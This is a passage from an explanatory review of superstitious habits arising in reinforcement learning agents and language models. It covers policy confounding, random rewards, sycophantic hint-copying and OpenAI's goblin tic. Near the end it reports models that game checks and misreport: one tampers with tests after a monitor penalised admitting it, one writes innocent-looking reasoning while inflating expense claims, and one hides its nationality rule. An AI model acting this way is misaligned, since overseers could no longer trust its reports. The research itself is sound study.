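Another habit in the same game probably had a purpose, though an observer could easily have called it superstitious. In earlier versions, teammates skated close together throughout the match. The developers suspected this was because of a rule that gave extra speed to anyone skating in another player's wake. After they weakened the rule, newly trained agents mostly skated apart. This comes close to an experimental test, although the developers were changing other parts of the game too.

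### Leaving the usual path

Policy confounding has better experimental support. Suau and colleagues define it in terms of what a network keeps from its observations. Let *s* be the full situation, including anything the agent remembers, and let Φ(*s*) be the part that the network uses. A policy π confounds this summary if, for some situation and action *a*,

*R*^π(Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ *R*^π(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*),

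or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward for the action in situations that match the summary and that the policy actually reaches. The right side also covers matching situations that the policy never reaches, as if an experimenter had placed the agent there.

The Key2Door environment illustrates the definition. It is a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent earns +1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 per step. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated how often an agent at location 6, next to the door, has the key. The figure is 83% if the agent moves at random and about 99.9% if it takes the best action 90% of the time.

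Suppose the network uses only the agent's location. For the well-trained agent, moving right at location 6 earns a reward of 1 almost every time, so the left side of the inequality is about 1. If an experimenter places the agent there and tosses a coin to decide whether it has the key, moving right earns 0.5 on average, so the right side is 0.5. The two sides differ, so the policy has confounded the summary. When the agent starts an episode at location 6 without the key, it walks into the door and earns nothing.

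A policy can also make an irrelevant observation useful. Suau and colleagues give the example of an agent that always takes the same route. Because the time then predicts the agent's location, its network can choose moves by the time alone. They also cite earlier work in which agents in more complex games used background clouds or the game timer as cues to their progress.

Suau and colleagues tested two algorithms in three environments: the maze with coloured signals, Key2Door and a grid called Diversion. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds. PPO, a policy gradient method, learns only from what its current policy has just done. DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, also learns from a store of older experience. After training the agents on the normal layout, the researchers forced them off their usual paths with ice, a new starting point or a diversion sign.

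PPO's performance on the altered layouts improved at first, then fell as the agent settled on one path. DQN kept performing optimally on both layouts long after it had found the best route when it had a store of 100,000 experiences. When it kept only the latest 10,000, it also got worse on the altered layouts, because the store had filled with near-identical journeys.

More randomness helped in the maze with coloured signals and in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. In the maze, DQN with the small store coped with the ice if it kept taking a random action 10% of the time, and PPO coped if 20% of its actions were replaced with random ones.

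To check that the network had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues changed the signal in the agent's record of past observations and measured how much its choices changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the signal strongly influenced the agent's choices near the end of the maze. By 100,000 steps, it influenced them only at the start. The agent's training score stayed high during this change.

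Suau later traced much of the problem to how the algorithm weights its experience. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, but it matters when a batch contains no examples of the rare case. If the baseline depends only on location, the advantage of an action is

(1 − *P*) × (value of this case − average value of the other cases),

where *P* is the share of visits to that location in which this combination of situation and action occurs. For an agent that takes the best action 70% of the time, moving right with the key accounts for 69% of its choices at location 6. The advantage of that move is about 0.31 × 0.13 = 0.04.

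| Best action taken | Has key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with key | Advantage of moving right without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | +0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | +0.006 | −0.994 |

Training on the total reward, with no baseline, gives every successful move to the right a weight of 1, even when success has become routine. Training on advantages reduces the weight of routine successes but preserves the weight of rare failures. In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well on both the normal and the altered layouts, while those trained without a baseline did badly on the altered ones.

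Most implementations of PPO then divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, which can make small advantages large again. When Suau added this step, the agents failed the altered Key2Door, so the step may explain why PPO did so badly in the earlier experiments. GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but Suau did not test it.

These experiments also offer some evidence on Ubisoft's remedy. Larger batches improved the performance of agents trained without a baseline in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the maze with coloured signals. A larger batch can help only if it includes unusual cases, which an agent that never leaves its path does not produce. Suau and colleagues built all three environments to expose policy confounding, so the results do not show how common it is elsewhere.

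### Pictures with no order

*Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement* (Jin, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) directly compares an algorithm with animals when rewards are random. Three rhesus monkeys saw two pictures at a time and received drops of water for some of their choices. One set of five pictures had a hidden order, and choosing the higher-ranked picture always earned the reward. A second set had no order. In each session the monkeys first saw four pairs from each set and later saw all ten.

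Under a neutral schedule, rewards for the unordered pictures came as often as the monkey had recently been earning them on the ordered set, about 75% of the time, whichever picture it chose. Under a discouraging schedule, the chance of reward for choosing a picture was

1 − 0.7^(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of trials in which the monkey had passed over that picture since last choosing it. The chance was 30% for a picture the monkey had just chosen, 51% after it had passed over the picture once and 66% after twice. Having a favourite therefore reduced the monkey's rewards.

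Jin and colleagues ranked the pictures by each monkey's choices and measured how steep the ranking was. They did the same for a simulated Q-learning agent fitted to the monkeys' behaviour. Even random choices give a steepness of 0.17, because sorting the pictures always produces some slope.

| Schedule for the unordered set | Random choice | Q-learning | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
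| Discouraging | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Under the neutral schedule, the agent developed preferences about as strong as the monkeys', although rewards did not depend on its choices. Under the discouraging schedule, the agent lost its consistent preferences, while the monkeys kept theirs. Preferences from the first part of the session carried over to new pairs in two of the three monkeys, but not in the agent.

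Q-learning failed under the discouraging schedule partly because of the fitting. For two of the monkeys, the fitted agent chose almost at random, so it would pick a picture it valued at 1 over one it valued at 0 only about 52% of the time. This supports the conclusion that rewards did not drive the monkeys' choices, but it is weaker evidence about how Q-learning would behave with other settings. There is still a general reason to expect the same outcome, because a learner that follows reward should give up a favourite that earns less reward than the alternatives, though it can keep one that doesn't reduce its reward.

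The monkeys also had relevant experience that the agent lacked. They had practised with ordered pictures for between a month and several years, and ordered pairs appeared among the unordered ones throughout each session. Jin and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have assumed every set had an order.

People behave similarly, though less persistently. Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning of predictable rules mixed with random reinforcement in humans*, found that most participants who learned the ordered set also ranked the random set under the neutral schedule. About 35% of the learners still did so when the schedule discouraged it. In a related experiment, *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement*, an optimised Q-learning agent could not account for people's choices.

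Artificial agents can also carry expectations from one task to another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents from scratch to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained many of them to find a different object. After the second stage, these agents were still drawn to features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them. An agent with the monkeys' training history might therefore behave more like the monkeys did.

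### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained agents from scratch at zero contingency while varying how often reward arrives or how often the agent acts. So the central prediction from the human experiments, that frequent reward strengthens a useless habit, is untested in these agents. Jin and colleagues used a neutral schedule with zero contingency, but at only one reward rate. Brown and Young varied the goals, the irrelevant objects and the order of training. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulation that varied how long an agent practised a rewarded lever press before pressing stopped being rewarded.

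In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of a language model on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, which the model already did before the experiment. The other copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered. Both copies also lost 0.2 points for starting with B.

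Across eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games. Their partners gave it in 634 and answered A twice, which carried no penalty, in 2,369. The partners had mostly dropped a habit that no longer affected their rewards, but the habit carried a penalty, so the result does not show what happens to a habit without one. Schulz also did not vary the reward rate independently, and was mainly interested in how quickly the copies learned a later task.

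The missing experiment would take little compute. Researchers could train several hundred small networks with a button that has no effect on reward, giving reward on 20%, 50% or 80% of trials and starting press rates at 20%, 50% or 80%, and record how far each network's press rate moves. Repeating this with and without a baseline would test whether frequent reward widens the drift only when there is no baseline, as the calculations predict.

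*The formation of superstitions in an uncontrollable environment* describes a human version, in which people tried to find sequences of key presses that earned rewards, although the outcomes did not depend on what they pressed. They tended to repeat a sequence after a reward and change it after a failure, and those who received frequent rewards converged on a few patterns.

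## Controlled experiments on language models

A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits learned from human text, so a useless habit seen after training may have existed before it. To test whether training caused the habit, researchers can fix in advance how a trait relates to reward, then train copies of the model that differ only in that relationship. Soubki and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, the first on a simulated policy and the other two on real networks.

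### A mark that cannot earn reward

The first experiment simulates marked answers whose chance of reward depends only on their hidden quality. The policy is a table of probabilities and uses no neural network. Each of the 512 prompts has 16 possible answers, which start out equally likely. Training runs for 2,000 updates, each using 64 prompts and eight sampled answers per prompt.

Soubki and colleagues kept the qualities and the chances of reward the same in every condition, and varied only how common the mark was and how strongly it correlated with quality, so average reward rose along the same curve in each condition. The mark became more common when good answers tended to have it and less common when poor answers did. Removing the mark from an answer would not have changed its reward, so only the mark's correlation with quality can explain the difference.

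No experiment demonstrates the shared-cause route more cleanly, but the table is much simpler than a language model. It can only choose among ready-made answers, so it never learns to add a mark to an answer that lacks one. A change on one prompt also has no effect on the others, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. The mark might spread further in a network, or the network might learn to separate the mark from quality.

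The researchers also compared the mark's progress with the Price equation. The two curves had to coincide, and did, because the equation is an identity and the simulation is small enough to calculate every term exactly. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so applying the equation to one requires estimating the covariance from a sample. The estimated total change ended within 0.0052 of the true change with at least 64 sampled answers per update, but the error reached 0.0244 with smaller samples.

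### Hints from another person

For the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter language model, on arithmetic problems such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four answer options. In most runs, each prompt included a hint in one of five wordings, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, regardless of the hint. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

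The researchers made the hints correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and trained a control group without hints. They ran each condition with three random seeds. For a given seed, every condition used the same questions in the same order.

A model that chooses D after a hint for D might have chosen D anyway. The researchers therefore gave the trained model each of 512 test questions twice, with a hint for a different wrong option each time, and counted how often it chose the first wrong option under each hint. The difference between the two rates is 0 if the hint has no influence and 1 if the model always copies it. This imposed-action test of the hint used wordings that the model had not seen in training.

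| Hints correct in training | Reward rate from always copying | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | – | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 90% | 2 of 3 |

Soubki and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy and treat it as a hitchhiker trait, because the reward depends only on the answer. But in all five runs that ended in copying, the hints were right more often than a guess would be, so copying raised the reward until the model could do the sums. The models in these runs had learned a shortcut rather than a pure superstition.

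In the 50% condition, copying the hint earned reward on only half the questions, while models trained without hints reached 99%. GRPO's group comparison can explain why a copying model keeps copying. If all eight answers to a question follow the hint, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. It learns only from groups in which some answers depart from the hint, and when half the hints are correct, a guess that departs from the hint is right just one time in six. Until the model can do the arithmetic, training therefore pushes it back to copying, which gives it no practice at arithmetic.

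The 25% condition comes closest to a test of superstition, because copying the hint and guessing earn the same reward. None of the three runs ended in copying, but this is weak evidence, because a habit that takes over in a third of runs would still be absent from all three 30% of the time. The test also lasts only while the model is guessing. Once the model learns some arithmetic, following the hint lowers its reward, so the experiment never includes a habit that stays both useless and harmless.

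Chance strongly affected the outcome. At both 75% and 90% hint reliability, two of the three runs learned to copy the hints and one did not, although all three started from the same model. The researchers calculated the Price estimates afterwards, from 101 saved versions of each model. Averaged over the three seeds, the estimates ended within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. This shows that sampling about a thousand answers per update is enough to estimate the change accurately in a real language model, but it does not explain why the model preferred copying.

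### Features inside the network

In their third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits inside a network that a reader could not see in the answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, on layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B-Base. An answer's trait score was a feature's highest activation anywhere in the answer.

The researchers chose 15 of the 32,768 features before training. Five had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers (about +0.25 to +0.27), five had the strongest negative ones (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five had almost none. They then trained the model for 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and repeated this with three seeds. Training could change only the layers after layer 12, so a given answer kept the same trait score throughout. A feature could therefore become more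 active on average only if the model wrote different answers.

The positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell, while the controls stayed near their starting levels apart from some temporary movements. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, although the model kept improving at the problems after that. The Price estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes from one update to the next.

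So an internal feature's correlation with reward before training indicates which way training will move it. But the experiment does not establish whether the features were passengers, because nobody identified what they represent, and some may belong to the reasoning that produces correct answers. The researchers also calculated the correlations across answers to 150 different questions. A feature that is active on easy questions would therefore correlate with correctness even if it made no difference among answers to the same question, and training does not favour such a feature.

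The early plateau may simply reflect the model learning to stop after its answer. The model had not been trained as a chatbot, and its prompt contained four worked examples before the real question. Such a model often continues the pattern by making up another question and answering that too. The grader took the last line of the form "Answer: N", so a model that solved the problem and then kept writing could lose its reward. Learning to stop would raise the score quickly, and any feature that responds to the extra text would fall at the same time.

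### Tests of forecasts

*Steepest Paths First* tests a formula that makes predictions using only the model as it stands before reinforcement learning. The paper applies the formula to response length in three settings and compares the predictions with the average number of tokens early in GRPO runs. The formula accounts for both the early lengthening and its reversal.

It has the same form as an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in 1979:

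change in average traits = **G** × β.

β measures how strongly selection acts on each trait, and the matrix **G** records how much the traits vary and how far they vary together for genetic reasons. A trait under no selection can change because it shares genes with one that is. In a language model, the parameters that two behaviours share have the role of the shared genes.

Apollo Research reports that it verified its own framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reasoning about how to obtain reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model.

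This prediction implies that training in varied environments weakens only some superstitions. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments and an odd phrase accompanies success in only one of them. The phrase gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement it would get if the model trained in that environment alone. Variety would not weaken a habit that accompanies success in every environment, such as a confident tone that the model adopts whenever it knows the answer, and it might even help that habit spread.

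### Rewards that ignore the answer

The closest counterpart to Skinner's experiment is to reward a language model at random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three kinds of misleading reward. A random reward gives 1 with a fixed probability, such as 50%, whatever the model writes. An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. The third kind rewards the model's most common answer on problems where that answer is wrong. The contingency between being correct and being rewarded is zero for the random reward and −1 for the inverted one. The reasoning about noisy checkers implies that the random reward should produce drift and the inverted reward should make the model worse.

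In 2025, Shao and colleagues showed that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become substantially more accurate when trained on random or incorrect rewards, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. Random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on MATH-500 by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards.

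Qwen2.5-Math often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning, although no program ran the code. The share of its answers that contained code rose from about two-thirds to more than 90%. This model's answers were more often correct when they contained code, so its accuracy rose as well.

When reward is random, no behaviour causes it. Writing code therefore didn't help earn reward in training, even though it helped solve the problems. The habit was superstitious if it spread because it happened to coincide with reward. But accidental reinforcement is as likely to weaken a habit as to strengthen it, so it doesn't explain why the same habit grew so reliably. Researchers have proposed several other causes.

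**Clipping** in standard GRPO limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy. For each token, the algorithm divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With a typical setting, a token in a rewarded answer stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a penalised answer stops once the ratio falls below 0.8.

| Probability of token | Rewards stop raising it at | Penalties stop lowering it at |
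|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Never (the limit would be 1.08) | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

Clipping can therefore remove part of a common token's penalties without reducing its rewards. If rewards and penalties are equally frequent, the token becomes even more common. Shao and colleagues suggested that this strengthens a model's existing tendencies, which for Qwen2.5-Math means writing code. The simple policy gradient rule does not have this bias. Soubki and colleagues did not use clipping in any of their three experiments, so their hitchhiker traits must have spread for another reason.

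*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's choices are, but disputes that this explains the gains, since a model can become more certain of a bad approach. It attributes the gains to how accurate the model already is. If half of all answers receive a reward at random, a model that gets seven of eight answers right will have an average of 0.5 wrong answers rewarded per group of eight, compared with 3.5 for a model that gets one of eight right.

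**Contamination** means that a model saw the test problems, and perhaps their solutions, before reinforcement learning began. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that this makes results on Qwen models unreliable. A random reward might be enough to make a model produce an answer it has memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* develops this idea by looking for the layers in which training switches the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which rules out in advance any other kind of improvement.

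In response, *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that the problems it used for training are not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This is some evidence against contamination, but it depends on the list being complete.

### Random rewards on new problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided leaked tests by generating new arithmetic problems. They worked mainly with OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. Copies from early in pretraining barely improved even when correct answers earned the reward. Later copies improved when correct answers were rewarded but gained little from random rewards. With copies from after the developers switched to a smaller, better-chosen set of training texts, some runs on random rewards reached high accuracy. The response to random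 rewards can therefore change within a single model family, and leaked test problems can't fully explain it.

To test the role of current accuracy, Mao and colleagues compared a copy of the model from the end of pretraining with one trained on 5 billion further tokens of the better-chosen text. Each copy wrote a set of answers, to which the researchers attached random rewards. They then trained both copies on both sets, keeping the rewards the same, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

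| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy trained on them | Accuracy before | Average change (points) | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set, so the quality of the rewarded answers cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later copy has abilities it does not yet fully use, and that random updates sometimes make these abilities more accessible.

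The best runs did much better than the average. In the second row, one run reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Drift would produce this pattern, because the sixteen runs would change in different directions and a few would happen to arrive at a way of answering that works well.

Drift that favours neither direction can produce an average gain, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Suppose a single preference controls accuracy, as with the button agent, and chance moves it by 2 in either direction. A model that starts at 13.5%, like the later copy, ends at 54% or 2%, which averages 28%. A model that starts at 2.5%, like the earlier copy, ends at 16% or 0.3%, which averages 8%. The later copy therefore gains about 14 points and the earlier one about 6, a ratio of about two and a half. Mao and colleagues observed ratios of nearly five and more than seven, and treating accuracy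 as one preference is crude. Still, the calculation suggests that part of the later copy's advantage may come from its starting point. By the same calculation, models with an initial accuracy above 50% should lose accuracy on average, which researchers could check.

Starting accuracy does not fully explain how much a model gains from correct rewards, though. Two copies of OLMo-2 both solved 3.5% of the problems at the start, but after training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

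Another experiment by Mao and colleagues narrows down which habits random rewards can strengthen. They replaced every training question with random tokens, leaving nothing to solve. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a line beginning with "####". In the other, the whole prompt was random. They ran each condition 32 times on a copy of OLMo-2 that initially solved 20.5% of real problems.

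The best run with the instruction reached 68.5% on real problems, while accuracy without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since the questions were nonsense, training cannot have taught the model to solve them and must have strengthened something the instruction brings out, such as working step by step or putting the answer where the grader looks for it. The second possibility would be easy to test by counting how many of the model's wrong answers before training had the right number in the wrong place.

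Random rewards thus seem to bring out tendencies the model already has from pretraining, much as free food brought out what Staddon and Simmelhag's hungry pigeons were already inclined to do. Researchers can distinguish such a tendency from accidental reinforcement only by comparing many runs on random rewards. Accidental reinforcement should strengthen different habits in different runs, while a bias such as the one from clipping should strengthen the same habit in most of them.

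### Same start, different habits

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) compared 60 runs in a less controlled setting. A small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Every run started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. In half of the runs, the model was told that it was being trained and could shape itself, while in the other half it was only asked to grade its answer.

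All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one expressed loyalty to a political party, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the identities it gave varied by run, from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". Many of the trained models also said they were conscious, which the original model always denied, but a good number of them answered yes to almost any question.

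A phrase that leads the model to give itself a higher mark does cause reward, so these habits are not superstitious in the strict sense. Which phrases became more common seems to have depended on luck, as in Geodesic's simulations, where an early lead grew by itself. The self-chosen reward probably enlarged the differences, since each change in the model also changed its grader. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test which parts of the design mattered.

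*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures drift more directly. In its experiments, a judge with a hidden trait, such as a preference between elephants and tigers, scores a model's output, which consists only of syllables or numbers. The trait can pass to the model through the scores, although the model gets no reward for preferring one animal to another.

Many developers penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. In two of the conditions with a Llama model, the researchers removed this penalty and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. They measured how far each change in the model's preference tended to reverse the previous one. This measure is zero in a random walk, where successive changes are unrelated. It was −0.81 with the penalty and −0.14 without it. The penalty had been pulling the preference back, and without it the preference moved almost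 like a random walk. The mathematics of the simple policy gradient rule predicts this movement for a preference that does not affect reward.

The hidden trait also took time to transfer. Early in one run, a quarter of the variation in reward within groups depended on whether the model's output was in a valid format. This share fell to 5% as the model learned the format. In the Llama conditions where the trait transferred, the transfer reached its halfway point between the 32nd and 64th updates. The trait remained after most groups had begun to receive identical rewards, which carried no information. A developer who checks for unwanted traits only in the first few updates could miss one like this, and stopping the reward signal would not remove it.

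### Asking a model what caused the outcome

Carro and colleagues gave language models the task psychologists use to measure causal illusions in people. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024), they described between 20 and 100 cases in ordinary prose, each stating whether a possible cause was present and whether an outcome followed. The contingency was always zero, meaning the outcome was equally likely with or without the possible cause. The model then rated the cause on a scale from 0 to 100. A 2025 follow-up, published under a longer version of the same title, focused on medical examples. All the models in the follow-up tended to infer causal links that the cases did not support.

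A rating scale that starts at zero exaggerates the illusion in people and may do the same in models, so an average rating above zero is weak evidence that a model shares the illusion. Stronger evidence would be ratings that rise with the frequency of the outcome while the contingency stays at zero, ideally on a scale that also allows negative ratings.

Researchers can also separate two possible sources of error by asking the model to count the cases. If it miscounts, the error comes from reading a long list. If it reports that 80% of patients recovered with the drug and 80% without it, but still rates the drug at 60, it is making the same mistake as the participants in the study by Ng and colleagues.

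Neither result would show whether the model acquires superstitious habits in training. The contingency task puts the whole record in the prompt, gives no reward and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning discards the record after each update and keeps only small changes in the parameters. A model could recognise from a list of patients that a drug is useless, yet open every answer with a phrase that never increased its reward. It could also misjudge the drug and have no such habit, because a policy gradient update does not depend on what the model believes about causes.

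An agent that keeps written notes could turn a mistaken judgement into a lasting habit without any further training. Suppose it restarts a server before a task, the task succeeds, and it writes down that restarting first is necessary. It will then read this note before every similar task and restart the server each time. Like an agent that always presses its button, it never finds out whether it would succeed without doing so.

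## Habits observed in deployed language models

In their experiments, Soubki and colleagues chose how a trait would relate to reward and then watched it spread. Investigators of a deployed model instead start with an odd habit and try to find out what in the training produced it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare published account of such a search by people who could look up the rewards.

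### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked its language for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

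Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced most of them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other responses.

The instructions for this personality, which were to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world, explain some of the difference. They might produce a few goblins without any special training, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

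Comparing answers to the same task is the right method, as the Price equation showed, but it does not settle what led to the higher score. The cause could have been the creature words themselves or a generally playful style that happened to include more of them. OpenAI gives both explanations, first saying that it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors, and later describing a loop in which playful style is rewarded and some of the high-scoring answers contain a tic.

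Words like "goblin" were a mild form of reward hacking if they raised the score, or a hitchhiker trait, like the mark in the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, if only the style did. OpenAI could test this by replacing each "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again, but it does not report doing so. Reward hacking seems more likely, since a goblin metaphor is an example of the playful language that the reward was designed to encourage.

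That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. One would expect this if training had raised a single preference that the network uses in both conditions. Adding 0.7 to the preference for a rare word roughly doubles its probability, whether it starts at 1% or 0.01%.

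Outside the Nerdy condition, the habit is closer to superstition, because the model also mentioned goblins under the default personality, where doing so did not earn the Nerdy reward. It is not a perfect example. The button agent kept pressing in the same situation where its presses had coincided with reward, whereas the goblin mentions spread from a setting where they probably did earn reward. In that respect they resemble the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right even after the coin had moved.

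Later training could then spread the habit without any reward. Developers often collect a model's answers and train a model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate every word of an example, including words that had nothing to do with why the developers kept it. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tic words. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the imitated data from that of the original reward.

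OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

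Goblin mentions fell when the Nerdy personality was withdrawn, but this is weak evidence that the model itself had changed. That personality produced two-thirds of the mentions, so withdrawing it would remove about that share even if the network stayed the same. A better test would be to train a model from the start without the reward or the affected data.

### Reasoning that does no work

Many language models now write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The reward usually depends only on the answer, but training credits everything in the trace as well. Caleb Biddulph argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) that traces therefore accumulate text that tended to precede reward but does not help to earn it.

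Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. They told the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, but the reward favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

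The model learned this rule within about 150 updates and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

Biddulph explains the irrelevant reasoning as follows. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by luck after writing about their jobs and degrees, and the update strengthens both the approval and the writing. Over many updates, the network learns to get from "Canadian" to "approve" in a single forward pass (one run of its computation, with no intermediate text). From then on, reasoning about jobs and degrees earns as much reward as any other reasoning, so the reward creates no pressure to remove it.

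Some evidence for this comes from the other rules that Arditi and colleagues tried, such as approving people by age or income. Training tended to make the model cite the relevant attribute more often if citing it had been correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less often if it had been correlated with wrong ones. The Price equation describes this same selection by correlation. The changes were modest, and the researchers had trouble defining when a trace really used an attribute.

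Biddulph also predicted that the trained loan model would no longer need its trace. Arditi tested this by forcing the model to begin with its recommendation. It followed the nationality rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% of the time under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model kept between half and two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Biddulph attributes the loss to the unfamiliar format.

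Another test suggests the opposite. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 traces that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model make a new recommendation with the old trace in place. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the traces had no effect, nearly all the recommendations should have changed.

The two results are compatible if the network can reach its answer either directly from the application or through the trace, and usually follows the trace when the two conflict. A trace that ends by calling the risk of default high has practically stated the verdict. The argument about jobs and retirement before it is the part that looks superstitious, and neither test separated that argument from the verdict.

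A comment on Biddulph's post describes a case in which the reasoning trace had no effect on the model's behavior. The commenter trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding larger payments and penalizing open plans to lie. The model learned to write an innocent-looking trace and then inflate the figures, and it still inflated them when the commenter deleted the trace.

Biddulph offers a more speculative explanation for a model's behaviour in an OpenAI experiment, where it could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalised any mention of this plan, the model wrote a long apparent attempt at the problem and then tampered with the tests anyway. Biddulph suggests that the model had deleted tests mostly after failing at a genuine attempt, so the reward for passing also reinforced making such attempts. On this explanation, the attempt was not there to fool the monitor,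 as it might seem.

The word "vestigial" is used both for reasoning that once helped a model get reward and for reasoning that never did. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on code, mathematics and logic kept their performance when researchers later removed the reasoning, and it concludes that the reasoning had supported learning at first. Reasoning of that kind led to reward early in training, so it did not begin as a superstition. The loan model's remarks about jobs probably never led to reward. Readers cannot tell from a finished trace which kind of reasoning it contains.

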